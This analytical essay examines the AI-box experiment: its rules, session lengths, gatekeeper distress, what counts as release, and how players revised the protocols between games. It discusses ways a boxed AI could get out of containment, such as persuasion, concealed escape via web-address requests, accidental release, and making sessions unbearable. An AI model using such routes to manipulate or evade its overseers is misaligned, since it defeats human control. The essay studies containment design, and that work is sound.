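A gatekeeper who refuses for two hours has therefore resisted roughly a fifth of what one human, Tuxedage, had prepared. Against a gatekeeper who slowed everything down threefold, he would have reached only two or three of his lines in that time. Datawitch imagined the real job as an eight-hour shift every day. Tuxedage's whole script would fit into the first two shifts, and an AI would presumably write faster and prepare more.

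Even small interruptions matter on this scale. Losing ten minutes means nearly 900 fewer words, more than half a line of argument. In the middle of pinkgothic's game, Tarwedge saw a notice that his computer would restart in 13 minutes, and he had to connect his phone to the channel. Double and DaemonicSigil used a chat page that they had to keep refreshing to see new messages. The 2002 protocol covers how to get a disconnected AI player back into the channel but not whether the clock stops in the meantime, though stopping it would be sensible.

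The table gives the length of every session mentioned here for which a player reported one.

| Gatekeeper | AI player | Length | Words | Words a minute | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McFadzean | Yudkowsky | about 4 hours | not reported | – | release |
| Leotal | Tuxedage | 6 hours | not reported | – | refusal |
| Tuxedage | Fjoelsvider | 1 hour 20 minutes | 7,066 | 88 | AI player conceded |
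| Alexei | Tuxedage | 2 hours 30 minutes | about 13,000 | 87 | refusal |
| Anonymous | Tuxedage | 5 hours | 17,000 | 57 | refusal |
| Tarwedge | pinkgothic | 2 hours 32 minutes | not reported | – | release |
| Not named (the slow gatekeeper) | not named | 2 hours 20 minutes | not reported | – | refusal |
| Datawitch | Ra | about 4 hours | not reported | – | release |

The six-hour figure comes from SoundLogic, who wondered how Leotal, the gatekeeper in Tuxedage's previous game, had held out so long. Alexei's game ran at almost the same speed as Fjoelsvider's, so the estimate of 10,600 words does not depend on one unusual pair of typists. The anonymous gatekeeper's game was much slower, perhaps because few people can keep up 88 words a minute for five hours.

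### Past the minimum

All three releases in the table came after the minimum time had run out, so the duty to stay doesn't explain most of them well. Datawitch and McFadzean could both have left about two hours earlier. Tarwedge is a doubtful case because he had been free to leave for only two minutes, didn't know his time was up, and presumably still felt obliged to stay.

Longer games do not necessarily cause releases. A gatekeeper stays for a third and a fourth hour because the conversation has become interesting or upsetting, and that may also lead to the release. The two longest games in the table ended in refusals. In one, Tuxedage discovered late that the anonymous gatekeeper had been misleading him. He then kept the man talking past the minimum to try to recover, but still lost.

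Alexei's game raises the opposite difficulty, because he had an appointment and left as soon as the agreed two and a half hours were over. Tuxedage suspected that Alexei would otherwise have stayed, and thought it plausible that the AI would then have won. Alexei himself reported coming close to releasing the AI a couple of times, which makes this more credible than the common belief among losers that they needed only a little longer. Tuxedage resolved to make sure that future gatekeepers had at least four hours free, even for a two-hour game.

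That advice suits the AI player. Gatekeepers may stop at the minimum, and an appointment is one of the better ways to make sure they do, because it sets the stopping time before the persuasion starts. A laboratory might well want its staff to have appointments. But whether the gatekeeper could have stayed affects what the experiment shows. Alexei's result shows only that he refused for 150 minutes, while the anonymous gatekeeper refused for as long as Tuxedage could persuade him to stay.

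### One message in place of two hours

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a version of the game with no minimum time, according to the LessWrong thread *AI box*, which quotes the proposal. The gatekeeper can end the game at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends beforehand that this is the first thing they will type. The AI player may prepare one sentence and send it the instant the game begins, before the gatekeeper can type anything. Yudkowsky had not played this version but thought he had a decent chance of winning it, if the stake were large enough, against someone who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box.

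The change gives the gatekeeper back the power to stop listening, which the minimum time took away. The AI player now has to get the gatekeeper's attention before trying to achieve anything else, which is a more realistic problem. Promising friends to destroy the AI at once also puts a little of the gatekeeper's reputation at stake.

One participant in the thread asked whether the gatekeeper could type the words without reading the message. If so, the AI player has no chance, and we learn nothing about persuasion. If the gatekeeper must read the message, the game again has a minimum duration, though only of a few seconds. Another participant noticed that whoever controls the chat channel can prevent the other player from typing, so an AI player who controlled it could survive by silencing the gatekeeper. The 2002 protocol happens to avoid this because the gatekeeper opens and controls the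 channel.

Even if played honestly, the variant would mostly measure curiosity. A gatekeeper who keeps reading because the first sentence was intriguing has only postponed destroying the AI, and knows that waiting poses no real danger. The variant also assumes that people would build an AI and intend to destroy it on sight. Another participant pointed out that an automatic switch could do that job, so putting a human in charge suggests that the makers want some AIs to survive.

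A LessWrong commenter has suggested a compromise in which the gatekeeper could shut the AI down at any time. If they did, both players would lose money, but the gatekeeper would lose less than by releasing the AI. This would defeat an AI player who relies on making the session unbearable, since shutting the AI down would always cost the gatekeeper less than giving in. The loss would also keep some pressure on the gatekeeper to listen, much as a real laboratory that shuts down its AI loses what it hoped to gain from it.

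### Withdrawal and concession

Psychology experiments follow a very different rule about stopping. The version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code that took effect in 2017 requires psychologists to tell people beforehand that they may decline to take part or withdraw after the research has begun, and what is likely to follow if they do. Psychologists must also mention risks and discomforts that could affect someone's willingness to take part. Afterwards, they must promptly offer a debriefing where participants can learn what the study was about and have any misconceptions corrected. If psychologists learn that a procedure has harmed a participant, they must take reasonable steps to limit the harm.

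Running the experiment at a university under either set of rules would conflict with the code. The 2002 protocol gives the gatekeeper no right to withdraw before the minimum time is up, and under the 2013 ruleset, leaving early counts as a win for the AI. The code does not bind two hobbyists on the internet, who may agree to almost any conversation.

Only the AI player can stop at any time, by conceding, a right Yudkowsky meant for emergencies. An AI player who interrupts the game to report that something serious has happened may be lying, because the rules permit any kind of lie. Conceding makes the report believable, because a player who has given up the game and the handicap has nothing left to gain by lying.

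The gatekeeper has no matching arrangement for an emergency. Anna can step out of character and tell Ben she is unwell, but Ben then has to decide whether to believe her, and if he concedes he owes her $20. A decent opponent would concede, but she should not have to depend on that, particularly with a stranger who may have prepared for weeks. The commenter on Datawitch's account who would not offer to play strangers disliked the idea of letting one be as mean as possible for two hours.

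A gatekeeper's consent is also weaker than it looks. A gatekeeper who has read the rules knows that the AI player may lie during the game, and in that sense agrees to it. But Double considered the game to have begun as soon as the players made contact, and told lies in the public invitation for gatekeepers. The psychologists' code forbids deceiving people in advance about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress, because they cannot consent to something they have been misled about. Players could agree that whatever they tell each other before the session, about its length or about subjects they want to avoid, must be true, without restricting what they may say during it.

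### Distress and aftercare

Some readers don't see why anyone would need protection. A commenter on Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* was baffled that words in a chat window could take an emotional toll when both sides knew the game was fiction. Others replied that some people find even e-mail draining, and that a stranger needs little skill to upset someone by pushing them to think about their own death.

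The players' reports support the replies. Datawitch's game felt like "a social marathon", and Datawitch lay with head on desk until Ra knocked on the door. After SoundLogic released the AI, Tuxedage spent almost as long looking after him as the game had taken, making sure he was all right and discussing what had happened. Tuxedage also described a method he had held in reserve. SoundLogic said it would probably have worked, and that he would have been seriously upset with Tuxedage for a long time.

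AI players describe even worse effects on themselves. Yudkowsky writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that losing his high-stakes games "wrecked" him for that day and the next. Tuxedage felt horrible for days after losing to Alexei and was disgusted by some of the methods he had invented, though all of them were within the rules. pinkgothic won, but was shaking at the end and spent several days feeling like a fraud who must have cheated without knowing it. Most of the detailed accounts come from AI players, so they may exaggerate the difference between the roles. Alexei wrote that he enjoyed his game as gatekeeper very much, but gatekeepers who had a bad time may have preferred not to write about it.

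These self-reports from a few volunteers can't establish how common such distress is or how long it lasts, but they are reason enough that anyone planning a study should expect it in both roles. Ordinary safeguards focus on the person being studied, but here the person doing the persuading would need the same attention.

Tuxedage's aftercare was effectively a debriefing, but he provided it only because he felt he owed it to SoundLogic, who had paid him. The 2002 protocol doesn't require a debriefing, and its secrecy rule can hinder one. A gatekeeper who wants to talk the session over with a friend or a therapist needs the AI player's permission to reveal what was said, and the AI player may have good reasons to refuse. An exception for such confidential conversations wouldn't harm the experiment, since neither a friend nor a therapist needs to publish the log.

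A right to withdraw could bias the results. If Anna could leave whenever an argument began to trouble her, some of the gatekeepers closest to releasing the AI would leave first, and their games would drop out of the results. A withdrawal should therefore be reported as a separate outcome, with the minute at which it happened, and not counted as a release or as a refusal under the full minimum. The AI would stay in its box, as it would if a real guard walked out, and readers would know that the gatekeeper had not heard the rest of the argument. Withdrawal should also cost the gatekeeper nothing, which is a reason not to fine people for shutting the AI down early. The simplest arrangement is to let Ben keep his $20 when Anna withdraws, so that she neither gains money by leaving early nor loses any she already had.

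## What counts as release and who settles disputes

Under Yudkowsky's 2002 protocol, the AI player wins only by convincing the gatekeeper "to really, voluntarily let it out". It doesn't count as a release if the gatekeeper types the words by accident or gives the AI something it could use to escape. The players have to agree on the outcome when the session ends, which is usually easy because the gatekeeper either says that the AI may go or doesn't.

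### A knowing and voluntary decision

Anna, the gatekeeper, has to know that she is letting the AI out, but her reasons may be based on lies. Ben, the AI player, wins even if she frees the AI because she believes a promise he made up. In Byzantine Laser's forum thread, a participant called King Shere half remembered a puzzle that shows the difference. A prisoner is due for release at a fixed time, and the guard has no accurate clock. The prisoner gives him a way to measure the time that is slightly wrong but passes the guard's inspection. The guard opens the cell a few seconds early, believing that the time is up. The protocol would count this as a release because the guard, though deceived, knew that he was opening the cell and meant to. It would not count if the prisoner had tricked him into turning a key that he thought would lock the door.

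"Voluntarily" is a looser word. It means roughly that Anna could have refused and that nobody bribed or threatened her outside the story. It can't mean she was free from pressure, because the rules allow the AI player almost any kind of persuasion within the chat. Her decision can also be voluntary even if she later changes her mind. After SoundLogic released Tuxedage's AI, someone asked him whether he stood by his decision, and he said that, having thought about it, he did not. He wouldn't call it purely spur-of-the-moment, since it had lasted quite a while, and suggested that he had gone through a "phase" of wanting to let the AI out.

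Counting such a release makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a box is secure, since a real AI needs its gatekeeper's agreement only long enough to open the box. But SoundLogic's change of mind is a reason not to treat a release as proof that the AI player had a good argument. The 2002 protocol doesn't say whether a gatekeeper may take back a release, but the 2013 ruleset forbids it.

### Escapes that do not count

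Besides the blueprint for a machine that would let the AI escape, the protocol gives another example of a disastrous mistake that doesn't make the gatekeeper lose the game. She gives the AI an "input-only" internet connection that can send any HTTP GET command. A browser sends a GET request to fetch a web page. The request contains the page's address, which can include text, so the AI could send messages to anyone who runs a web server, while its keepers would think it was only reading.

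Under this rule, the AI player who complained about bureaucracy lost even though the gatekeeper granted the AI databases, video feeds and nanobots, according to *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*. Anyone who knew only the outcome would think the AI had been contained, but a real laboratory that granted the same requests might have lost control of its AI.

Yudkowsky defined release strictly because he wanted to defend the claim that a transhuman AI can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and an AI player could win through a concealed escape route without changing the gatekeeper's mind. An advocate of boxing who overlooked the trick with web addresses could call it a technical detail to check for next time, but one who knowingly let the AI out would have no such excuse. The strict definition therefore makes the AI player's task harder and each release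 more convincing, but it makes refusals less reassuring.

The definition leaves out accidental release. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) says that the box experiments provide data on how an AI might convince people to release it deliberately, but that nobody had explored how it might get them to open the box by accident. An action that frees the AI can look harmless, especially if the AI's messages reach people who don't understand the significance of plugging something in. Arenamontanus made a similar point in Byzantine Laser's thread, saying that people might free an AI without opening its box by running a program for it on a connected computer, following advice that seems innocuous, or building something.

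An AI might also ask for much less than freedom. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper on the danger of running code sent by extraterrestrials, describes a scenario in which a boxed AI offers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing capacity. Under the 2002 protocol, Anna could agree to that request, and to ten more like it, without any of them counting as release.

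### Who controls the facts

| Matter | Who decides | What the other player can do |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests and inspections | AI player | The gatekeeper may disbelieve or ignore them |
| How and why people built the AI | AI player | The gatekeeper need not care |
| Whether a requested week has passed | AI player | The gatekeeper may still refuse afterwards |
| An unusual setting, such as a gatekeeper who is the American president | Both, preferably in advance | – |
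| Whether the AI goes free | Gatekeeper | The AI player may argue |
| What the rules mean | Gatekeeper | The AI player may argue |

Ben decides what Anna finds in the AI's code because the AI can supposedly rewrite it, but that doesn't explain why he also decides the result of every other test. If doctors give the AI's medicine to hospital patients, the AI can't alter the results from inside its box, yet the protocol lets Ben decide whether the patients live. The reason must be practical, since Anna could otherwise refute anything Ben offered by announcing that it had failed.

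Ben cannot use his control over facts to declare that he has won, because the protocol gives Anna sole power over the decision to release the AI. His AI might present a proof that Anna will release it, and the proof would have to be valid because Ben supplies the result of every inspection. Anna can accept the proof and still refuse, which makes the story inconsistent but keeps the AI in its box. She can also dismiss a claim that the AI already controls half the world's computers, because the experiment assumes sealed hardware with a single channel to the outside.

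The line between the fiction and real life is harder to draw when a fact is worth something to the players themselves. Suppose that Ben writes novels, Anna is a keen reader, and the AI he is playing offers to tell her how his unfinished one ends. The AI might plausibly know this, but Anna would enjoy finding out, so the offer resembles a bribe. One player suggested treating the ending like the cure for cancer, so that the AI announces it has provided the ending and Ben keeps it to himself. This is a good solution because the AI can still make its offer without Anna receiving a real reward.

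A game can also end without a clear result if the players leave facts about the setting undecided. *AI box role plays* reports one such session and recommends agreeing on the backstory first. The 2002 protocol would have settled most disputes over undecided facts in the AI player's favour, but agreeing in advance is fairer if the facts could decide whether a sensible person would release the AI.

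Anna can ignore these facts by dropping out of character and reminding Ben that he is a man at a keyboard. Tuxedage recommended this as a defence and had not seen any ruleset that forbade it. The story can't trap her if she does this, but a real gatekeeper could not escape in the same way, so a refusal that depended on it is poor evidence that a real box would hold. Stepping out of the story could also make Anna more willing to release the AI, since it reminds her that nothing terrible will happen if she does.

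### A demanded cure for cancer

Suppose Anna says she won't let the AI out unless it gives her a cure for cancer, and Ben replies that it has. Without the rule that makes this cure real within the story, Anna could beat any human opponent by asking for something only a real superintelligence could produce.

Anna then has the cure tested, and Ben reports that the patients have recovered. She can't object that they all died. But she had only said that she would refuse without a cure, not that she would release the AI once she had one. Even if she had promised to release it, the rules wouldn't make her keep her word. A commenter on Tuxedage's post pointed out that a gatekeeper could take the cure and say she had been joking, and that the AI could also break its promises once it was free. He concluded that the scenario should end in an impasse.

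Anna also has a good reason to refuse. A working cure shows that the AI is capable, but a hostile AI that wanted to get out would have reason to provide one too. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* adds that the cure might consist of blueprints for nanobots, and raises the question of whether we should build and release them if we don't understand how they work. Under the protocol, Anna may build them and still win, because accepting the cure does not count as deciding to free the AI. She could then reply as another gatekeeper planned to reply to every offer, by saying that it might well be so but she wouldn't let the AI out either way.

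Under the rule, she can still refuse, but not for the reason she first gave. Ben met her condition, so she must find another reason or refuse without one. That may be uncomfortable for someone who likes to think of herself as reasonable, but the protocol explicitly permits illogic and simple refusal.

### One gatekeeper, without advice

Yudkowsky allowed only one gatekeeper because he was testing a claim that advocates of boxing make about themselves, that an AI could not persuade them to release it. If colleagues could overrule the gatekeeper, a refusal might show only that the colleagues were stubborn, and a release might show that they had worn the gatekeeper down. With one gatekeeper, it is clear whom the AI player has to persuade.

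This also puts more pressure on her than a laboratory should put on an employee, because she can't share the responsibility and nobody can point out a mistake she misses. Decivre, a participant in Byzantine Laser's thread, proposed taking the decision away from whoever talks to the AI, just as psychologists regularly talk to prisoners but aren't given the keys to the cells.

### The variants

Yudkowsky listed five further tests that others might try, each of which would answer a different question. He advised setting aside much more time for anything so complicated.

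| Variant | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Several real gatekeepers, all or most of whom must agree | Can an AI persuade a group whose members can correct one another? |
| One gatekeeper who plays a whole committee | Does it help one person to consider the case from several points of view? |
| A gatekeeper with the ability but not the right to release the AI | Can an AI persuade someone to break the rules? |
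| Several gatekeepers who can each release the AI but have the right to do so only together | Can an AI win over one insider in private before the others stop them? |
| A judge who decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted a disguised means of escape | Can an AI get out without anyone deciding to free it? |

Byzantine Laser expected the failure rate to drop sharply with several researchers, especially once there were three. Whether it drops depends on how many of them must agree to a release. Let *p* be the chance that the AI player persuades any one gatekeeper, and suppose the three decide independently. The chance of release is *p*³ if all three must agree, 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ if two are enough, and 1 − (1 − *p*)³ if one is enough. The values of *p* below are invented.

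| Arrangement | *p* = 30% | *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 30% | 60% |
| Three, all of whom must agree | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| Three, two of whom must agree | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| Three, any one of whom can open the box | 65.7% | 93.6% |

Requiring all three members to agree to release the AI is a strong defence. Majority voting offers little protection at 30% and makes matters worse at 60%, while letting any one member release the AI is dangerous at either level. Real committee members also influence one another. A member whom the AI has persuaded may keep arguing its case after it stops typing, and a sceptic may change the others' minds back. Arenamontanus warned that badly organised groups can be very stupid. Organisers could learn how much the discussion matters by asking each member for a private verdict before it begins.

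None of this arithmetic applies to a simulated committee, because Anna supplies all the opinions. She may already raise objections on behalf of imaginary friends, but in this variant her imaginary colleagues would also have votes. If Ben persuades Anna, they will probably agree too. The variant is easy to run, though, and it might show whether a habit of voicing objections helps.

A gatekeeper without the right to release the AI would have to betray an employer to release it, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* names the employee who frees an AI for ideological reasons as a real risk. In the version where several gatekeepers each hold a key, they also talk privately with the AI and may report those conversations to one another truthfully or falsely. This version would test whether gatekeepers can detect that a colleague has changed sides, which a single-gatekeeper game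 can't test.

The variant with a judge comes closest to the accidental escapes that the *Guidelines* describes as unexplored. Anders Sandberg had some reason to think such a game would be easy for the AI. He told Yudkowsky that his gaming group had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman character with a bad reputation, but later added that the character had no restrictions at all, which made it frightening to the players but not particularly useful for planning.

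The judge would have a difficult job because Ben has only typed that his AI is handing over a blueprint, and there is no blueprint to inspect. If Ben could reveal afterwards that it contained a trap, he could win with any gift Anna accepted. If he couldn't, the judge would have to guess. Ben should therefore describe the trap to the judge before offering the gift, and the judge should decide what a competent inspection would find. They would also need to agree on what counts as being out, since a copy of the AI on an unplugged disk has left the box but can't do anything until someone runs it.

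The judge would also take over part of Anna's authority. Anna could hardly rule on disguised escapes herself, because a gatekeeper who misses a trap will sincerely say that nothing escaped.

### Could the AI player lie about the rules?

Michael Wiik called the protocol ridiculous and objected that the AI player's promise to follow it might be the first lie. Yudkowsky replied that the AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. His reply depends on the gatekeeper having both final authority over the rules and the duty to announce a release.

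Because the gatekeeper announces the result, the AI player cannot win by cheating about what counts as release. If Ben, playing the AI, tricks Anna, the gatekeeper, into typing "You are out" and claims victory, she doesn't announce a win.

Giving the gatekeeper final authority works less well against bribery. She can report a bribe, but if she takes it, outsiders see an ordinary release, and her consent shows only that she could be bribed. Threats are worse still, because a frightened gatekeeper may not dare to use her authority.

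Anna may also be a poor judge of a breach that has already influenced her. Suppose Ben steps out of the story and argues that a release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. The protocol bans "real-world considerations", but its examples are all payments and threats, so it is unclear whether his argument is allowed. Anna decides, and she is unlikely to disallow an argument that has convinced her.

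Yudkowsky's reply therefore protects the gatekeeper from an AI player who cheats, but it gives outsiders much less protection against the two players deceiving them together. Wiik had asked what the experiments would prove, which is mainly a question about what outsiders can conclude. Outsiders' best safeguard is that the loser announces the result, because people rarely falsely claim to have lost unless they are cooperating with the winner or care more about the cause than the game.

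Anna could also let the AI out, regret it, and use her authority to rule, wrongly, that the release didn't count. Ben could argue with her, but he couldn't publish the log without her consent. An independent reader would help with such disputes. One person read the log of SoundLogic's game against Tuxedage and confirmed that the players followed the rules. Such a reader can catch a breach in the chat, but not a payment that the players arranged by phone.

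## How the rules were revised after games had been played

It is often unclear which rules applied to a game, because players changed them between games, so an independent reader can't check whether the two players followed them. The people who changed the rules already knew how earlier games had ended.

### A protocol written after two wins

The 2002 protocol was a revision that Yudkowsky wrote after his two runs. The only agreed rules for those runs were secrecy and a minimum time. He called the protocol a "suggested interpretation" of the test. He mentions no incident that made it necessary, but says he wishes he had specified the gatekeeper's part earlier.

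The revised protocol restricted both players: the gatekeeper now had to engage with the AI's arguments, and the AI player could no longer offer bribes. It is hard to say which player gained more.

Yudkowsky's statement that he had already obeyed the AI player's rules gives some reassurance that he didn't bribe anybody. But he chose the rules knowing what he had done to win, and people seldom write rules that would disqualify their own success, even when they are trying to be fair. The two runs therefore can't count as tests of the protocol, only as evidence that two people released an AI under looser rules.

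### A loss and a win under the old rules

In January 2013 Tuxedage played the AI against Leotal and lost. Leotal had expected a battle of wits for bragging rights and found the game "emotionally wrecking". Tuxedage swore never to play again, but claimed that losing had convinced him an AI player could win quite easily. He later admitted that it would be bad to claim this without backing it up with a victory.

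About seven months later, Tuxedage played gatekeeper under the 2002 protocol. His opponent, Fjoelsvider, believed that an AI could easily escape, so this time the AI player was the one defending a confident claim. Tuxedage had not prepared. Halfway through, he wondered in a chat message whether he could persuade the AI to stay in its box, and someone whose name he removed answered "Do it!" He persuaded it, and Fjoelsvider conceded.

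The person who answered was probably a spectator, in which case Tuxedage came close to breaking the rule against talking to friends during the session. The two words of encouragement probably didn't decide the game, but they came from the kind of side conversation that he banned soon afterwards.

### The 2013 ruleset

After playing once in each role, Tuxedage complained that the 2002 protocol let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, or browse the web during the session. Leotal's account doesn't suggest that he had done either, so Tuxedage seems to have been closing a loophole he noticed in the text rather than one that had made him lose a game.

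He called his changes a set of alterations, so the rules he didn't alter stayed in force. The AI player could still lie, invent the AI's history and supply the results of tests. The table lists the changes.

| Matter | 2002 protocol | 2013 ruleset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The gatekeeper must talk to the AI and remain engaged | The gatekeeper must read and answer what the AI writes, without multitasking |
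| Leaving before the minimum time | Forbidden, but with no stated result | The AI player wins |
| Real-world offers | The AI player may not make them | Neither player may make them |
| Changing the stakes | No rule | The gatekeeper may not withdraw them once the game has begun; the AI player may lower them afterwards |
| Disputing a release | The gatekeeper has final authority over what the rules mean | The gatekeeper may not take the release back, or argue that it doesn't count or that the method was invalid |

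Extending the ban on real-world offers to both players closed a loophole. Under the old wording, a gatekeeper who stood to lose $750 could have offered the AI player $100 to concede.

The rule on lowering the stakes is more doubtful. A reader of *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested*, in which Double advertised for a gatekeeper, asked why only the AI player could lower them. Presumably this is because only the gatekeeper paid for losing in Tuxedage's games, and only the person owed a debt can forgive it. Forgiving part of the debt would be kind to a gatekeeper who had taken the game badly. But a gatekeeper who hopes for this has less reason to refuse to let the AI out, and outsiders can't tell from the published stake what the loser paid.

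The ban on disputing a release stops a gatekeeper who regrets letting the AI out from overruling the result. But it also weakens Yudkowsky's protection against cheating, which relied on the gatekeeper's authority. Taken literally, the new rule would stop a gatekeeper from objecting even if the AI player had used a forbidden method.

Only the gatekeeper is required to answer. Tuxedage reminded AI players of this advantage when he advised them to set the pace. A commenter on Double's announcement pointed out that an AI player could exploit it by replying at random intervals, and said he would concede if he had to stare at a blank screen for half an hour. Requiring both players to answer within, say, five minutes would solve this without making either player's task much harder.

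It is also unclear what counts as an answer. A reader of *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again and won* took the rule to mean only that the gatekeeper may not deliberately ignore the AI. Tuxedage himself advised gatekeepers to give half-hearted replies to difficult questions. A half-hearted sentence may take no more thought than "k", and no rule can make a gatekeeper take an argument seriously.

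### SoundLogic's release and the effect of the changes

Tuxedage played his first game under the new rules against SoundLogic, who released the AI. Tuxedage won despite a mistake halfway through that, in SoundLogic's opinion, hurt his chances. He posted the ruleset on 4 September 2013 and had announced the victory by the next day, so most outsiders had little or no chance to examine the rules before they heard the result.

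Somebody asked both players whether the AI would have won under Yudkowsky's rules. Tuxedage thought he would still have won this game as the AI, but that his chances against other gatekeepers would have been very slightly lower. He had designed the ruleset to favour the AI player marginally by removing the worst things a gatekeeper could do. Another participant, evidently SoundLogic, said the changes patched a few holes and doubted they had made a difference. He said he would have been too curious to ignore the AI easily anyway.

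These answers make sense for a curious gatekeeper who had paid to play. The new rules matter more against a gatekeeper who intends to ignore the AI. Tuxedage's low estimate is also hard to reconcile with his own account. He relied on rapid arguments and wrote that the duty to respond had helped him use them. Perhaps he would have managed without it, but the players could not replay the game to find out.

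### Letting the gatekeeper decide the facts

Alexei, Tuxedage's next opponent, feared that the rules gave the AI an easy way to win. He thought that if the AI player announced, for example, an algorithm that compelled the gatekeeper to open the box, he would have to obey. Timwi had already complained in *About the AI Box Experiment* that the AI player could win within seconds under Yudkowsky's rules, and wondered why Yudkowsky had taken so long. A reader of Double's later announcement had a similar worry. He wanted to offer the AI its freedom in a few thousand years or more, but expected the AI player to reply that the time had already passed.

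Under the 2002 protocol, the gatekeeper can accept any fact in the story and still refuse to release the AI. Readers have misunderstood this often enough to justify adding a sentence to the rules stating that no fact in the story can release the AI unless the gatekeeper decides to release it.

Such a sentence wouldn't have addressed another of Alexei's concerns, that he might feel compelled to release an AI if its makers had taken extraordinary care to make it safe. People who want to box an AI only until they know it is safe need a gatekeeper who responds to such evidence, so this isn't a loophole.

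According to Tuxedage, the two first considered several new rules, such as a story in which the gatekeeper finds the AI on a computer in the desert, so that no competent organisation could have built it. These grew into "a monstrous web of rules". They settled on a single change to the 2013 ruleset, which let Alexei, as gatekeeper, decide the facts instead of the AI player and make them up during the game. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day it stayed in the box, he could reply that nobody died in this world.

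The change greatly reduced the pressure on Alexei, because he could declare that any evidence the AI offered was false. His refusal therefore shows little about what he would have done if the facts had favoured release. It also can't be compared directly with SoundLogic's release, because the two men faced different tasks.

Tuxedage later called the change a mistake and blamed it on overconfidence, a liking for challenges and the wish to keep the game simple. But he refused to use it as an excuse and said it should have lowered his chances only slightly. Alexei was convinced that he would have lost without it. Each may have been generous to the other, and a rematch wouldn't show how much the change mattered, because Alexei now knew how Tuxedage played.

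The anonymous gatekeeper played under the 2013 ruleset without this change and also kept the AI in its box. He planned to steer the conversation towards subjects he knew he wouldn't take seriously. This worked for a long time, although he had to read and answer every message. Eventually Tuxedage found a way, within the rules, to make him care about the discussion, and he thought he might well have given in if he hadn't read Tuxedage's earlier reports. SoundLogic could have read the report on the loss to Leotal but not the one on his own game, so the two gatekeepers had different chances even though they played under the same rules.

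### When the gatekeeper leaves

The rule that a gatekeeper loses by leaving has drawn the most direct criticism. One LessWrong commenter objected to any ruleset that lets the AI win without an explicit release. The commenter argued that if an AI player won by driving the gatekeeper away, the game would show that people leave unpleasant conversations, not that someone can be talked into releasing a dangerous AI.

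Another player partly agreed but saw why the rule might exist. If the gatekeeper's charity receives a donation whenever the AI stays in its box, a gatekeeper who may leave freely can secure the money by walking out immediately. He suggested treating an early departure as a draw, since the AI hasn't escaped but there is little point in building an AI that nobody will talk to.

A rough calculation shows how much the criticism matters. Suppose an AI player has a 30% chance of obtaining a release if gatekeepers of a certain kind are open to persuasion, and a 2% chance if they are not. A release is then 15 times as likely in the first case, so it is good evidence that they can be persuaded. Now suppose that, in either case, another 20% of gatekeepers leave because they can't stand the conversation. If departures count as wins, the AI player wins 50% of the time in the first case and 22% in the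 second, so a win is only 2.3 times as likely in the first. The percentages are invented, but any rule that counts both outcomes as wins weakens the evidence in this way.

Counting departures separately from releases would still leave the evidence flawed if both cost the gatekeeper the same amount. Under the terms of Alexei's game, leaving early would have cost him $1,050 in total, as much as letting the AI out. A gatekeeper who only wanted the session to end would have had no financial reason to leave rather than type a release, so some apparent releases might really be departures.

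A draw would remove this problem if it cost the gatekeeper no more than a refusal. Alexei would have paid $300 either way, so he would have gained no money by leaving early. In a game with a charity donation, a draw would cancel the donation, so leaving at once would no longer earn anything. The draw would ease the pressure on the gatekeeper, and some AI players would lose wins they could have had under the 2013 ruleset, but those wins are the weakest evidence of persuasion.

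### Threats of psychological harm

Double chose the 2013 ruleset for the game against DaemonicSigil but dropped the monetary stakes, believing that both players had enough reason to play well. The rules on stakes therefore did not apply. While preparing for the game, Double drafted a warning that threatened lasting psychological damage, then removed that line because it might have broken the ban on real-world threats.

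The rules don't settle whether the AI player may send text that distresses the person playing the gatekeeper. They clearly forbid the AI player from sending thugs to the gatekeeper's door, and they clearly allow the AI to threaten the gatekeeper's character with torture. Distressing text fits neither case, because the AI player sends it as part of the game but it distresses the real person reading it.

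One sentence of the ruleset seems to address the point, but two players read it differently. It permits the AI "to say anything with no real world repercussions for any statement parties have said". One player took this to mean that the AI may not say anything that has consequences in real life. The other thought it meant that the AI may say anything, and that promises and threats made in the game don't bind anybody afterwards. Only the second reading would allow a serious attempt to harm the gatekeeper. After hearing it, the first player decided to ban such attempts explicitly in his own games.

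Double concluded afterwards that the line should have stayed in, because there had been no plan to carry out the threat and the rules allow the AI player to lie, even about breaking the rules. This is a fair reading of the text, but it would leave the gatekeeper with almost no protection, since a threat puts pressure on anyone who believes it. To be useful, the ban would have to cover any threat to harm the gatekeeper in real life, including a bluff.

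Readers of Double's announcement disagreed about how far such protection should go. One thought that any method meant to force the gatekeeper to disconnect violated the spirit of the experiment. Another replied that organisers should explicitly warn gatekeepers about unpleasant methods but still allow them, because the game is supposed to simulate a real AI. A warning would at least let people decline, but it would also change who takes part, since the most easily upset people would be the most likely to decline.

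The first of these readers also wanted a way to distinguish facts the AI player establishes from lies the AI tells. In the 2002 protocol, Yudkowsky's example of a skipped week puts the event in brackets, outside the AI's speech. Players could bracket every established fact in the same way, so that a gatekeeper would know whether the patients had recovered or the AI had only claimed they had.

### Results under different rules

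By the end of December 2013, Tuxedage had won two more games as the AI, against DEA7TH and another anonymous gatekeeper. He gave his record as three wins and three losses, which excludes the game he played as gatekeeper.

| Opponent | Tuxedage's role | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leotal | AI player | apparently the 2002 protocol | refusal |
| Fjoelsvider | gatekeeper | 2002 protocol | AI player conceded |
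| SoundLogic | AI player | 2013 ruleset | release |
| Alexei | AI player | 2013 ruleset, but the gatekeeper decides the facts | refusal |
| Anonymous | AI player | 2013 ruleset | refusal |
| DEA7TH | AI player | not reported | AI player won |
| Second anonymous gatekeeper | AI player | not reported | AI player won |

Three wins in six games can't be treated as a 50% success rate because the games didn't all measure the same thing. Only two definitely took place under the same unaltered rules, and they had opposite results. If the last two followed the 2013 ruleset, the word "won" doesn't establish that the gatekeeper released the AI. The game against DEA7TH took place over Skype, and Tuxedage didn't say whether they used speech or text.

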